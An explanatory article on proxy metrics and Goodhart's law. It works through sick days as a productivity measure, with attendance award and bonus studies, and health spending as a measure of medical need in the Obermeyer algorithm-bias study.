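# Proxy metrics and the true objective in deployed machine learning systems

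## What a proxy metric is and how it can diverge from the objective

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of an outcome they want but cannot easily measure. Machine learning systems depend on proxy metrics at every stage because software can only learn from, search over and report on recorded quantities. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn, but its software works with grades, and a hospital wants its patients to get well, but its software works with diagnosis codes and bills. The substitution does little harm while the proxy and the outcome move together, but it causes problems when the proxy improves and the outcome does not.

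Suppose a restaurant owner wants her guests to enjoy their meals. That is her *objective*, the outcome that the people running a system want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Enjoyment isn't recorded, so she tracks her average star rating on a review site, which is a *proxy metric*. She has also noticed that guests leave less food on good nights. The weight of the leftovers is a *side-effect metric*. It moved with the objective in past data, but it is neither the objective nor a large part of it, so she can change it without improving the objective, for instance by serving smaller portions. A company that judges productivity by counting sick days is also using a side-effect metric. Now suppose the owner buys software that predicts which guests will return, and it learns from a record of who booked again within three months. That record is the *label*, the recorded outcome that a predictive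 model learns to predict.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a model, a company or a person searches for ways to raise a metric. A waiter who occasionally asks a cheerful table for a review applies a little, while a restaurant chain that tries four hundred wordings of the request and keeps the one that brings in the most stars applies a lot. The pressure need not come from an algorithm. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* treats competition between people or firms as the social counterpart of optimisation inside an AI system.

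People use proxies because the objective is slow to appear, expensive to measure or impossible to observe. The value of an education, for example, becomes clear decades after the final exam. Nutrition researchers ask people what they eat because this is cheaper than measuring it, though the answers are inaccurate. Sometimes people choose a proxy because the data already exist. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) gives the example of the h-index, a score for scientists computed from citation counts. Its inventor recommended it partly because anyone could look it up in an existing database. Manheim also credits metrics with real improvements in business, medicine and education, and many proxies work well for years. Choosing a proxy is harder when people have never agreed on the objective. If half of a school board wants employable graduates and the other half wants curious ones,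 there may be no number that tracks what the board as a whole wants.

### The three jobs of a metric

Suppose a company installs a model to sort job applications, with the objective of hiring people who will do the work well. The model learns from the performance ratings of past employees, so those ratings are the label. Engineers then tune the system to raise a score, the share of shortlisted candidates whom managers agree to interview. (In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this score is called the reward.) Six months later, the head of personnel uses a third number, the days it takes to fill a vacancy, to judge whether the system works and decide whether to renew the contract.

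Each of the three can be wrong on its own, with different consequences. A label records the past, which the model cannot change. If managers gave better ratings to people who resembled them, a well-trained model will reproduce that favouritism. The algorithm that used health spending as its label for medical need failed in this way. A reward is easier to exploit, because the system searches for whatever raises it, including methods nobody had in mind. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by predicted human approval, provide this kind of reward. The number used to judge the system affects what people do. It can lead them to keep a bad system running or end a good one, and staff who know about it start working towards it.

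Many deployments use one quantity for two or all three jobs. This saves effort and also removes the chance that two numbers will conflict.

### Four relations between metric and objective

When someone acts to change the metric, the effect on the objective depends on how the two are causally related. A correlation in past data does not show which relation holds, because all four relations below produce a correlation.

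The metric may be *part of the objective*, as lunch revenue is part of a restaurant's total revenue. Raising the metric raises the objective by the same amount if the other parts stay the same, but often they change too. For example, an owner who moves her best cook from dinner to lunch will lose some dinner revenue.

A proxy may be *a cause of the objective*. Attending class helps students learn, so a rule that raises attendance should raise learning. The size of the gain depends on why students attend. Manheim points out that students forced to attend may sleep or disrupt the lesson, and then the school gains nothing. A cause can also have diminishing returns, as when the tenth hour of revision in a day adds less than the first.

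When the metric is *an effect of the objective*, changing the metric directly does nothing to the objective. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of someone who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. An effect can still be an excellent indicator. For example, a thermometer is a good guide to a fever as long as nobody puts it in cold water.

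Finally, the metric and the objective may both be *effects of a shared cause*. Changing the metric alone again leaves the objective unchanged. Changing the shared cause moves both, but can weaken the correlation between them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) illustrate this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* with two school tests whose scores correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills test-taking in general, scores may rise on both tests, but pupils will then differ less in that skill. The correlation will probably fall, making one score a poorer guide to the other, though pupils may be no worse off.

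In practice, one has to ask how an intervention affects the metric. In *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, Mateusz describes the sound arrangement as a chain in which the intervention changes the objective and the objective changes the metric. Any path from the intervention to the metric that bypasses the objective can raise the metric without improving the objective.

### Goodhart's law

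The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither version explains why this happens. Garrabrant proposed at least four mechanisms, which his paper with Manheim worked out in more detail.

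**Regressional** divergence occurs because selecting for a high metric also selects for whatever separates the metric from the objective. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who may be much shorter. Garrabrant considers this the mildest of the four forms and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the metric is not exactly the objective.

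**Extremal.** Extreme values of the metric may occur in conditions where its usual relationship to the objective no longer holds. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In the first, the analyst fitted a formula that was too simple, which was close enough within the range of the data but is badly wrong outside it. In the second, the formula was right within that range but a different relationship applies beyond it, as when wind exceeds what a gauge can register and the readings fall short of the true speed.

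In the **causal** form, someone intervenes on the metric, or on something connected to it, and the intervention breaks the link between the metric and the objective. One example is a person who takes up basketball to become taller. Another is a teacher who alters grades, which raises the metric without teaching anybody anything. Manheim and Garrabrant add a case in which a planner understands the system well enough but still spoils the relationship, because building enough windmills on a windy site changes the wind. Garrabrant's test for the causal form is whether the problem occurs when someone raises the metric but not when they only select cases where it is already high.

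In the **adversarial** form, people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own aims. For example, aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height. *Proxy failure* gives the example of the 1902 rat bounty in Hanoi. The government wanted fewer rats and paid for rat tails, but people could collect the money by cutting off tails without killing the rats. Garrabrant thinks this form was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation. It can work through any of the other three, since a person who wants to exploit a metric can look for its extreme cases or interfere with its causes.

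### How much of a high score is real

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Write G for the objective, e for the error and M for the metric, and suppose that

M = G + e

where G and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. The metric is unbiased: on average it equals the objective. Someone reads off a value m and wants to know what value of G to expect.

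For normal quantities the expected G is a fixed fraction of m; call the fraction β. To find β, work out the average of the product G × M in two ways. First, G × M equals G² + G × e. The second term averages to zero because the error is independent of the objective, which leaves var(G), the variance of the objective. Second, for any given m the expected G is βm, so the product averages to β times the average of M², which is β × var(M). Variances of independent quantities add, so var(M) is var(G) + var(e). Setting the two answers equal gives

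expected G, given m = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

If the objective and the error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a system that scores 4 points above average is, as a best guess, 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are luck. The essay *How much do you believe your results* derives the formula through an imaginary programme of medical trials, then triples the standard deviation of the error. The error's variance becomes 9 against 1 for the objective, and the fraction falls to one tenth. Truman Kelley published a version of the formula for school tests in 1927. As Wainer (2000) explains it, the best estimate of a pupil's true score lies between the observed score and the average of the pupil's group, and it is closer to the average when the test is less reliable.

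If every candidate's score carries the same amount of error, the top scorer is still the best bet, but by a smaller margin than the scores suggest. Unequal error is more dangerous. In the essay's second programme, a thousand treatments go through fairly precise trials, and a thousand others that are equally good on average go through noisy ones. Nearly all the best results come from the noisy trials, but after the correction almost none of those treatments belongs in the top ten. The same thing will happen to a team that compares versions of a model on test sets of very different sizes and picks the highest score.

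The independence assumption matters as well. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it and let the error have a covariance c with the objective, which turns the fraction into

(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(e) + 2c)

When c is zero, this is the same as the earlier formula. If the objective varies more than the error, as they assume, the fraction stays positive, and increasing the metric keeps increasing the expected objective. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, if var(G) = 1, var(e) = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so the expected objective falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point on the metric.

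Under their assumption, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that among cases above a high threshold, the correlation between metric and objective shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, but the expected objective keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart. An analyst who looked only at the top scorers would conclude that the metric had stopped working, but would be wrong to discard it.

Under a normal distribution, however, very large errors almost never occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how common such errors are. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the metric further does not help the objective, from a strong form, in which it harms the objective. When large errors are common and large values of the objective are rare, a very high score is most likely the result of a very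 large error. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form in which the biggest errors tend to occur when the objective is low, so the expected objective falls towards its minimum as the metric rises. Their example is mathematical, and they note that how often real metrics have such errors is still an empirical question.

### Wrong from the start, or broken by use

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* reasonably objects to calling the regressional form Goodhart's law, arguing that a measure which was imperfect before anyone used it, and is no worse afterwards, has not "ceased to be a good measure". Whatever the name, it matters in practice whether a measure was always imperfect or got worse once people used it.

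A metric can be wrong before anyone optimises it, or it can become wrong when people act on it. The performance ratings already reflected favouritism when the company exported them, and comparing them with a better measure of the work could have revealed it. Validity tests, which check whether a number captures the concept it stands for, are designed to catch such faults. In Manheim's example of the second kind, a teacher correctly notices that students who ask questions learn more, then announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students respond by asking more questions, including some that get in the way of learning. Because the announcement caused the fault, only a check made afterwards could find it.

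Regressional error sits between these cases: it is present from the start, but selection concentrates it in exactly the options that people choose.

### Why nobody notices

The usual checks cannot reveal the divergence because they use the same proxy metric. A data scientist tests a model by holding back some of the records and comparing the model's predictions with their labels, which come from the same source as the training labels. If the ratings in the hiring example favour people who resemble their managers, the held-back ratings do too, and a model that has learned this favouritism scores as more accurate. Garrabrant likens held-back data to a second proxy whose error is independent of the first one's. This is true of errors caused by how the records happened to be split, but a flaw in the labels affects both sets.

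A dashboard has the same limitation because it displays only M, so a 4-point rise looks the same whether it came from G or from e. Telling them apart requires measuring the objective another way, and often nobody is assigned to do that. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) observes that most automated systems for making decisions about people rely on risk models that developers benchmark for predictive accuracy, with no mechanism for holding anyone accountable for the results. Some of these systems fail to improve health, schooling or employment even though their models are accurate on the training data.

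Two education programmes have been evaluated by their effect on students rather than by predictive accuracy. An observational study suggested that Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school had little or no effect on how pupils fared. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Accuracy figures could not have distinguished the programme that worked from the one that apparently did not.

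Organisations may also lose interest in checking a proxy against the objective. Manheim describes managers who forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and come to treat it as the goal itself, which management researchers call surrogation. These managers see no reason to pay for a second measurement.

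## Sick days as a measure of productivity

An employer who wants productive staff but has no good measure of output may count sick days instead. The count takes almost no extra work, since payroll already requires a record of who was away and why. It applies equally to a cashier and an accountant, whose output would be hard to compare directly. It also describes one person, whereas a shop's sales depend on everyone who works there.

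The reasoning is partly sound. Someone who stays at home usually produces nothing that day, and a replacement may not make up for it. *Worker Absence and Productivity*, a study of teaching, found significant productivity losses when teachers were absent before their pupils' exams but not when they were absent afterwards, which suggests that the absences themselves caused the losses.

Illness also slows people down when they are at work. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Timothy Gubler, Ian Larkin and Lamar Pierce on three years of health and efficiency records from an industrial laundry company with a wellness programme. The average worker's productivity apparently rose by 4%, and workers whose health improved gained 10% or more. If poor health causes both absence and slow work, people with many sick days will also produce less, on average, on the days they work.

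Sick days are therefore connected to output in two ways. Attendance affects output, and health affects both absence and output. A rule that brings people to work without making them healthier can affect output only through attendance.

### What the count leaves out

If two people work equally fast and one takes five sick days in a 220-day year while the other takes none, their output differs by about 2.3%. Differences in speed can easily have a larger effect. The 10% gain among the laundry workers whose health improved is equivalent to 22 days a year, and the average gain of 4% to roughly one working day a month. Those figures describe changes in the same workers over time. Colleagues in the same job also differ in skill and experience, so the gaps between them are probably wider.

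The count also omits work people do while ill, which researchers call *presenteeism*. An employee who spends a week at her desk with flu adds nothing to her sick-day total, however little she gets done. If she infects two colleagues who then stay home, the absences go on their records.

The total number of sick days also doesn't distinguish between reasons for absence. A day in bed with a fever, a day of shirking and a day when a father calls in sick because his child is ill each count as one. People with a chronic illness, a disability or a relative to look after may be absent more often than others, however much they produce on the days they work.

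Sick days partly reflect the job rather than the person. In *Contributions of physically and mentally demanding working conditions to sickness presenteeism*, a study of younger municipal employees, days of absence and days worked while ill (presenteeism) both increased with the demands of the work. Mentally strenuous work was associated with presenteeism, either alone or combined with absence, but not significantly with absence alone. An employer who looked only at absence would miss the staff who respond to strain by working while ill.

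National sick pay rules matter too. *Variation in presenteeism by generosity of statutory sick pay* compared 35 European countries and found that workers in countries with generous sick pay were 8 percentage points less likely to work while ill, after adjusting for other differences. This is an association, and countries differ in many ways that a survey cannot capture. Still, a company with branches in two countries could easily record more sick days in one even if the staff there are just as healthy and diligent.

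### The same count with a gain or a loss

Suppose a worker is ill on 10 days a year and produces 60% of her normal output when she works ill. At first she takes 8 of those days off and works the other 2. Her employer then cracks down on absence and, although her health has not changed, she takes 2 days off and works 8.

| | Before the crackdown | After the crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| Days ill | 10 | 10 |
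| Days taken off | 8 | 2 |
| Days worked while ill | 2 | 8 |
| Output lost on days off | 8 × 1 = 8 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Output lost on days worked ill | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 |
| Total direct loss, in days of output | 8.8 | 5.2 |

The crackdown reduces the direct loss by 3.6 days. However, the worker now spends 6 more days at work while ill, and each of them may reduce output later, because she infects a colleague or takes longer to recover. If each extra day leads to a later loss of 0.3 days of output, the total later loss is 1.8 days and the firm is still 1.8 days ahead. If each leads to a loss of 0.9 days, the total is 5.4 days and the firm is 1.8 days worse off. The sick-day count falls from 8 to 2 in both cases.

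The break-even point is 0.6, which is what she produces on a day when she works ill. Having an ill person work increases total output only if the output lost later is less than what she produces that day.

Now suppose she was well on 6 of the 8 days she took off. The crackdown then gains the firm 6 full days of output without spreading infection or slowing her recovery. Her count of sick days again falls from 8 to 2, so an employer who sees that fall cannot tell whether the firm has gained 6 days, gained 1.8 or lost 1.8. The firm's total output is unlikely to show which happened, since 1.8 days is less than 1% of a working year and ordinary changes in demand would hide it.

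### What working while ill costs

The outcome of the example depends on the cost of presenteeism, or working while ill. Hassard and Dulal-Arthur, in *What do we know about workplace presenteeism?*, cite a Deloitte estimate that poor mental health costs British employers £51 billion a year. Presenteeism accounts for £24 billion of that, roughly three times as much as absence. *Sickness presenteeism*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), puts the cost of presenteeism at no less than that of sickness absence.

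If these estimates are right, a sick-day count covers the smaller part of what illness costs an employer. But the estimates do not show that ill people should stay at home. In the example above, more days are lost to presenteeism than to absence after the crackdown (3.2 against 2), yet the total direct loss is lower than before. A high national cost of presenteeism may mean only that people work through many mild illnesses. To decide whether a particular person should come in, an employer would need to know the cost of one more day at work, which the national totals do not give.

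The totals are also rough. Hassard and Dulal-Arthur report that across 24 studies, the share of workers who had worked while ill ranged from 35% to 97%. Part of this spread arises because European researchers usually define presenteeism as going to work ill, while North American researchers usually define it as the resulting loss of productivity. A person who works well through a cold counts under the first definition but hardly at all under the second.

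Nearly all the figures are self-reported. *Measuring, valuing, and incorporating patient and caregiver productivity costs in economic evaluations* found 25 questionnaires for measuring lost productivity, all of which respondents fill in on their own, recalling periods of one week to three months. Nineteen of the questionnaires had evidence of validity, and only fourteen had evidence of reliability, meaning that they give consistent results.

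Converting the answers into lost output requires a further assumption. *Association of working conditions with employer's cost of presenteeism and sickness absence*, another study of municipal employees, took absence from official registers but estimated presenteeism from a score for ability to work. It assumed that each point below 9 meant a productivity loss of about 5%, so an employee with a score of 7 would count as about 10% less productive. Researchers had validated the method in the Finnish food and forest industries but not in the public sector. The estimate of presenteeism is therefore also a proxy metric, and it is less precise than the sick-day count, so a manager who has both will probably pay more attention to the count.

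CIDRAP's *Study links working while sick to higher risk of future absence* describes a survey that followed 4,180 South Korean employees from 2019 to 2022. Those who had worked while ill had 30% higher odds of a later absence through illness. For someone who would otherwise have a 10% chance of being absent, that means a chance of about 12.6%. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, since people who work while ill may have had worse health to begin with. The figure also covers only whether people were absent later, so it can't be used in the example as the number of days of output lost.

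Working while ill can be harmless or useful. BAuA mentions evidence that it may help people with certain chronic muscle and joint disorders, and it can keep people with other chronic conditions in employment. The loss from an extra day worked while ill probably differs greatly between someone with a stiff back at a desk at home and someone with influenza in a crowded kitchen. Values of 0.3 and 0.9 are each plausible for some illness in some workplace.

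How an employer treats absence appears to influence how often people work while ill. Hassard and Dulal-Arthur cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) that found a correlation of 0.39 between strict absence policies and presenteeism, the strongest correlation it reported. This does not prove that strict policies cause people to work while ill, but it is consistent with the example.

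### An attendance award at a laundry plant

Most research on absence has no record of what each person produced. Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016) had such a record in *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, a study of five industrial laundry plants in the American Midwest, one of which had introduced an attendance award.

According to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, workers qualified each month if they had no unexcused absences and never arrived more than five minutes late. At a plant-wide meeting, everyone who qualified put their name in a hat, and one person won a $75 gift card. The chance of winning was about one in fifteen, so a place in the draw was worth about $5. The public recognition probably mattered more than the money.

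Gubler and colleagues compared the change at this plant with the change at the other four over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The comparison would cancel out changes common to all the plants, such as a general rise in demand for clean sheets.

Average lateness fell, so the award was a success if judged only by punctuality. The improvement came from workers who had often been late, and they went back to arriving late once they could no longer win that month. Some workers also called in sick to stay eligible, since under the rules a worker who was going to be ten minutes late could keep her place in the draw by missing the entire shift.

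Workers who had above-average attendance before the award was introduced became 8% less efficient at their daily laundry tasks, although the award did not depend on how fast they worked. Gubler and colleagues attribute this to a sense of unfairness, because the plant was now rewarding other people for something these workers had always done without reward. Nightingale (2016), in *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity*, reports that the plant as a whole lost 1.4% of its daily productivity. Over a 220-day year, that is about three days of output per worker.

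This is good evidence that attendance and output can move in opposite directions in the same workplace. However, only one plant had the award, and the researchers did not choose it at random, so another change at that plant, such as a new supervisor, could explain some of the loss. The award also targeted lateness and unexcused absence rather than illness, so the study does not estimate what happens when a firm penalises sick days. It does show workers using sick days to protect their record on the two measures the award targeted.

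### A cash bonus that raised absence

The best experimental evidence on paying people to attend comes from a German supermarket chain. A regional manager wanted to offer apprentices a cash bonus for attendance. Another region had introduced a similar scheme for other staff but had never systematically evaluated it. Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang persuaded the company to run a randomised trial first, which they report in *When Bonuses Backfire* (2023).

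The researchers assigned whole stores to a cash bonus, a time-off bonus or no bonus, so that apprentices in the same store had the same terms. The analysis covers 346 apprentices in 232 stores: 144 with the cash bonus, 53 with the time-off bonus and 149 in the control group. For one year, each month without unplanned absence earned an apprentice a point, and three points were worth either €60 or an extra day's holiday. A full year without unplanned absence earned either four days off or €240, which was more than a quarter of a typical month's pay.

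Apprentices in the control group missed 4.1% of their working days that year. The cash bonus raised absence by 2.2 percentage points, an increase of 53%, or more than five extra days per person per year. The standard error is compatible with an increase anywhere from about 4% to about 100%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The estimated effect of the time-off bonus was an increase of about 10%, but the group was too small to distinguish this from no effect or a modest reduction.

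The increase came from first-year apprentices, among whom the effect was nearly twice the average. Second-year apprentices showed no significant effect. The increase among first-years continued for at least six months after the bonus ended. Alfitian and colleagues think the offer of money gave newcomers the impression that missing work was fairly normal. In a survey after the trial, apprentices who had been offered cash felt less guilty about missing work when they were well and less bound by their contracts to attend. Only 104 people answered, and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, so the explanation is less secure than the effect.

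Alfitian and colleagues report absence and survey answers but no sales or output, so their results do not measure productivity. Five more days of absence are not necessarily five more days of lost work. In the control group, 74% of those surveyed completely agreed that they sometimes came to work sick, against 54% in the cash group. Some of the extra absence may therefore have been illness that apprentices would otherwise have brought into the store, in which case the five days overstate the lost work. But the cash group also reported less guilt about staying away when well, which suggests that some of the extra absence was by apprentices who could have worked. The survey is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

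The company also counted absences from the vocational school that apprentices attended one or two days a week, although apprentices do not serve customers while at school. When Alfitian and colleagues left out the school days, the cash bonus still raised absence, by slightly more than when those days were included.

The company dropped its plan for a bonus because absence rose by 84% in the cash group between the months before the trial and the trial year, compared with 22% in the control group. Germany had a severe flu epidemic that winter, and without the control group, a manager might have blamed the flu for the whole increase. If the bonus had instead cut absence because apprentices came to work ill, it would have looked like a success even with a control group, since the trial didn't measure output.

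Attendance payments sometimes work as intended. Alfitian and colleagues cite two experiments, one with factory workers in South Africa and one with teachers in India, in which a cash bonus reduced absence. They suggest that longer-serving employees already know what their workplace expects of them, so they learn less from an offer of money.

### A model trained to predict absence

Attendance awards, such as prize draws and points schemes, put pressure on a few hundred people. A predictive model could apply the same metric to every applicant and every shift. The following case is hypothetical.

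A supermarket chain trains a model to predict how many sick days each person will take in the next year, using the sick days in the payroll record as the label. The inputs include age, job, store, type of contract, distance from home and, for current staff, past absence. The model would probably predict well, because workers in the Korean survey who had taken sick leave had about three and a half times the odds of being absent again. It also does well on held-back records. Then somebody labels the prediction a "reliability score", and managers start to read it as a forecast of productivity, although the model was trained and tested on sick days, not on how much work people do.

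Suppose the model correctly predicts that one applicant will take 3 sick days a year and another will take 12. In a 220-day year, the first works 217 days and the second 208. If the second produces 10% more per day, her annual output equals about 229 of the first applicant's days (208 × 1.1). She would match the first applicant's output by producing only 4.3% more per day. The chain hires the less productive applicant even though the model made no error. A more accurate model would not help, since it would choose the less productive applicant more consistently.

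The chain has no absence record for most applicants, so the model has to rely on whatever correlates with absence. It could use gaps in employment or a history of part-time work, both of which are common among people who have been seriously ill or have cared for relatives. Removing health information from the inputs would not prevent the model from using these signals.

If the chain gives fewer shifts to people with high predicted absence, their sick-day totals will fall because people can't call in sick on days they aren't scheduled to work. Some will also come in ill because they need the money. Hassard and Dulal-Arthur list financial insecurity among the reasons people avoid taking time off. The payroll data will then appear to show that the new schedule reduced sickness.

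Once employees know that a score based on sick days affects their promotion, some will work while ill and others will use holiday to recover. The next year's record will then depend less on who was ill and more on who felt able to take sick days. When the chain retrains the model on that record, the label's meaning will have changed even though its name and units are the same.

The ranking would also reproduce any inconsistencies in how absences are recorded. In the German chain, each store manager was responsible for recording absences. If one manager records every missed hour as an absence and another lets people make up the time, the model will learn to predict more absence in the first store. Staff in the most demanding departments would rank lower too, partly because the work makes them ill. The chain could detect much of this by comparing the scores with output records, where it has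 them.

### Where absence is the quantity wanted

Sick-day records are an excellent source for decisions that depend on absence itself. A store manager who needs 20 people on the tills on Saturday has to predict how many of those on the rota will turn up, regardless of how fast each of them scans groceries.

Suppose that each person has a 4.1% chance of being absent, the rate in the German control group, and that absences are independent. If the manager puts 20 people on the rota, the chance that all of them come is 0.959^20, or about 43%. With 21 people, the chance that at least 20 come is about 79%, and with 22 it is about 94%. She can weigh the wages of one or two extra people against the risk of long queues.

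Absences are correlated, because flu spreads between colleagues and many people fall ill in the same weeks. A model that accounts for the season, the day of the week and local infections should therefore predict them better than a fixed percentage. Its accuracy on held-back records would be a relevant test, because the label is the quantity the manager wants to predict. Most of its value would come from predicting the total for a store or department, so it would not need to score individuals. Since the manager uses the forecast to arrange cover, staff have little reason to hide their illnesses.

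Absence records can also be useful as a prompt to investigate. If sick days double in one warehouse but not in others, someone should check the lifting equipment, the shift pattern and the supervisor, because the work may be making people ill.

Absence is a more informative measure of productivity when people are absent often. The teachers in the Indian experiment were away about 35% of the time before the bonus. In a 220-day year that would be 77 days, enough to outweigh most differences in how well people teach when present. An employer whose staff take five sick days a year learns far less from counting them.

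## Health spending as a measure of medical need

American hospitals have used a model with a fault similar to that of the hypothetical supermarket's absence model. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, and hospitals used the predictions to decide who most needed extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the predictions were accurate, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost.

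Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model closely, because its maker usually keeps the training data and the label secret. Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, scores and label as well as the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the fault to its cause.

### How the hospital chose patients

The model selected people for *high-risk care management*, a programme for patients with complex health needs. Patients in the programme get extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses who help coordinate their care. The programme is expensive, so hospitals offer it to few people. By industry estimates, models of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

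At the hospital in the study, the model used the previous year's insurance claims, which recorded each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Its designers left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The hospital ranked patients by the resulting score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. For each patient above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor information about the patient and asked whether the programme would help. It did not ask doctors about patients with lower scores.

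The study covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the test is whether

average Y, given R, for Black patients = average Y, given R, for White patients

The researchers ran the analysis twice, first with spending as Y and then with health. They measured health mainly by the number of chronic conditions active that year, but also used blood pressure readings and laboratory results.

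### Accurate on cost, wrong on illness

The model predicted spending well. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, a difference of about 3%. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of about 4%.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients' illnesses were also more severe. At the same score, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier research, that difference in blood sugar implies about 30% higher mortality.

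Both results hold because the hospital and other providers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients were much sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and their average costs were higher ($8,442 against $7,540), so comparing average costs without accounting for illness would suggest that providers spent more on them.

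Even with insurance, poorer patients may not get to a doctor because they lack transport or cannot leave a job or a child for an appointment. The relationship between patient and doctor also affects care. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, more of them accepted preventive care when the doctor was Black. Black patients in the hospital's data had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit with illness going untreated until it is serious.

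Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps at the 97th percentile to estimate how many places the fault affected. Each swap replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, and the swaps stopped once the next two candidates were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That 46.5% measures the gap, but a better model could not reach it. The swaps used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance. They also left out sick White patients below the cut-off, who had an equal claim to a place.

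### Three models with different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, to see how much depended on the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on a random two thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third.

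For each model, the researchers took the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and calculated that group's share of total costs, avoidable costs and active conditions in the test data.

| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
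| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on and reasonably good at predicting the others. The total-cost and chronic-conditions models were only half a percentage point apart on avoidable cost. Yet changing only the label, from total cost to chronic conditions, nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

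Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance notably similar, which slightly overstates how close they were at identifying illness. The group picked by the chronic-conditions model had 41% more active conditions than the group picked by the total-cost model. But it accounted for 12.1% of total costs, against 16.5% for the other group, so a hospital that compared the models on total cost would have rejected the one that was better at finding sick people.

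The total-cost model here is separate from the commercial one and was trained on this hospital's own patients rather than a national sample, so its 14.1% is not directly comparable with the 17.7% above.

### Why accuracy could not reveal the fault

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a patient's spending, and a Black patient's spending is $1,800 lower than that of an equally ill White patient. (The first number is invented and the second is close to the study's.) If n is the number of conditions,

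White patient's spending = 2,000 × n

Black patient's spending = 2,000 × n − 1,800

A model that predicts spending perfectly gives the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with 4 conditions and a Black patient with 4.9. The difference of 0.9 conditions is the $1,800 spending gap divided by the $2,000 cost of one condition. Prediction error does not cause this difference, so more data or a better method would not reduce it. A test on held-back records would not reveal it either, because it would only compare predicted spending with actual spending.

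*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this proxy with the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. The oximeter estimates the right quantity but is less accurate for Black patients, and comparing its accuracy by race can reveal the problem. The playbook also describes an imagined hospital whose team leader calls its model a "risk engine" and cannot name the variable it predicts, so an investigator has to find it in the developer's promotional material. A word like "risk" makes it easy to assume that the model predicts illness.

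*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl, 2024) sets out the condition that, among people with the same true need, a label such as spending should not depend on which group they belong to. When spending fails this condition, training a separate model for each group, a common remedy for unequal accuracy, may add to the unfairness. In the example above, the model for Black patients would learn to subtract the $1,800.

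Extra inputs can also do harm. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future cost, using an artificial dataset that the 2019 researchers had released to imitate the original records without exposing patients. One model had 150 inputs covering demographics, current health and past spending, and the other had only the 128 on current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

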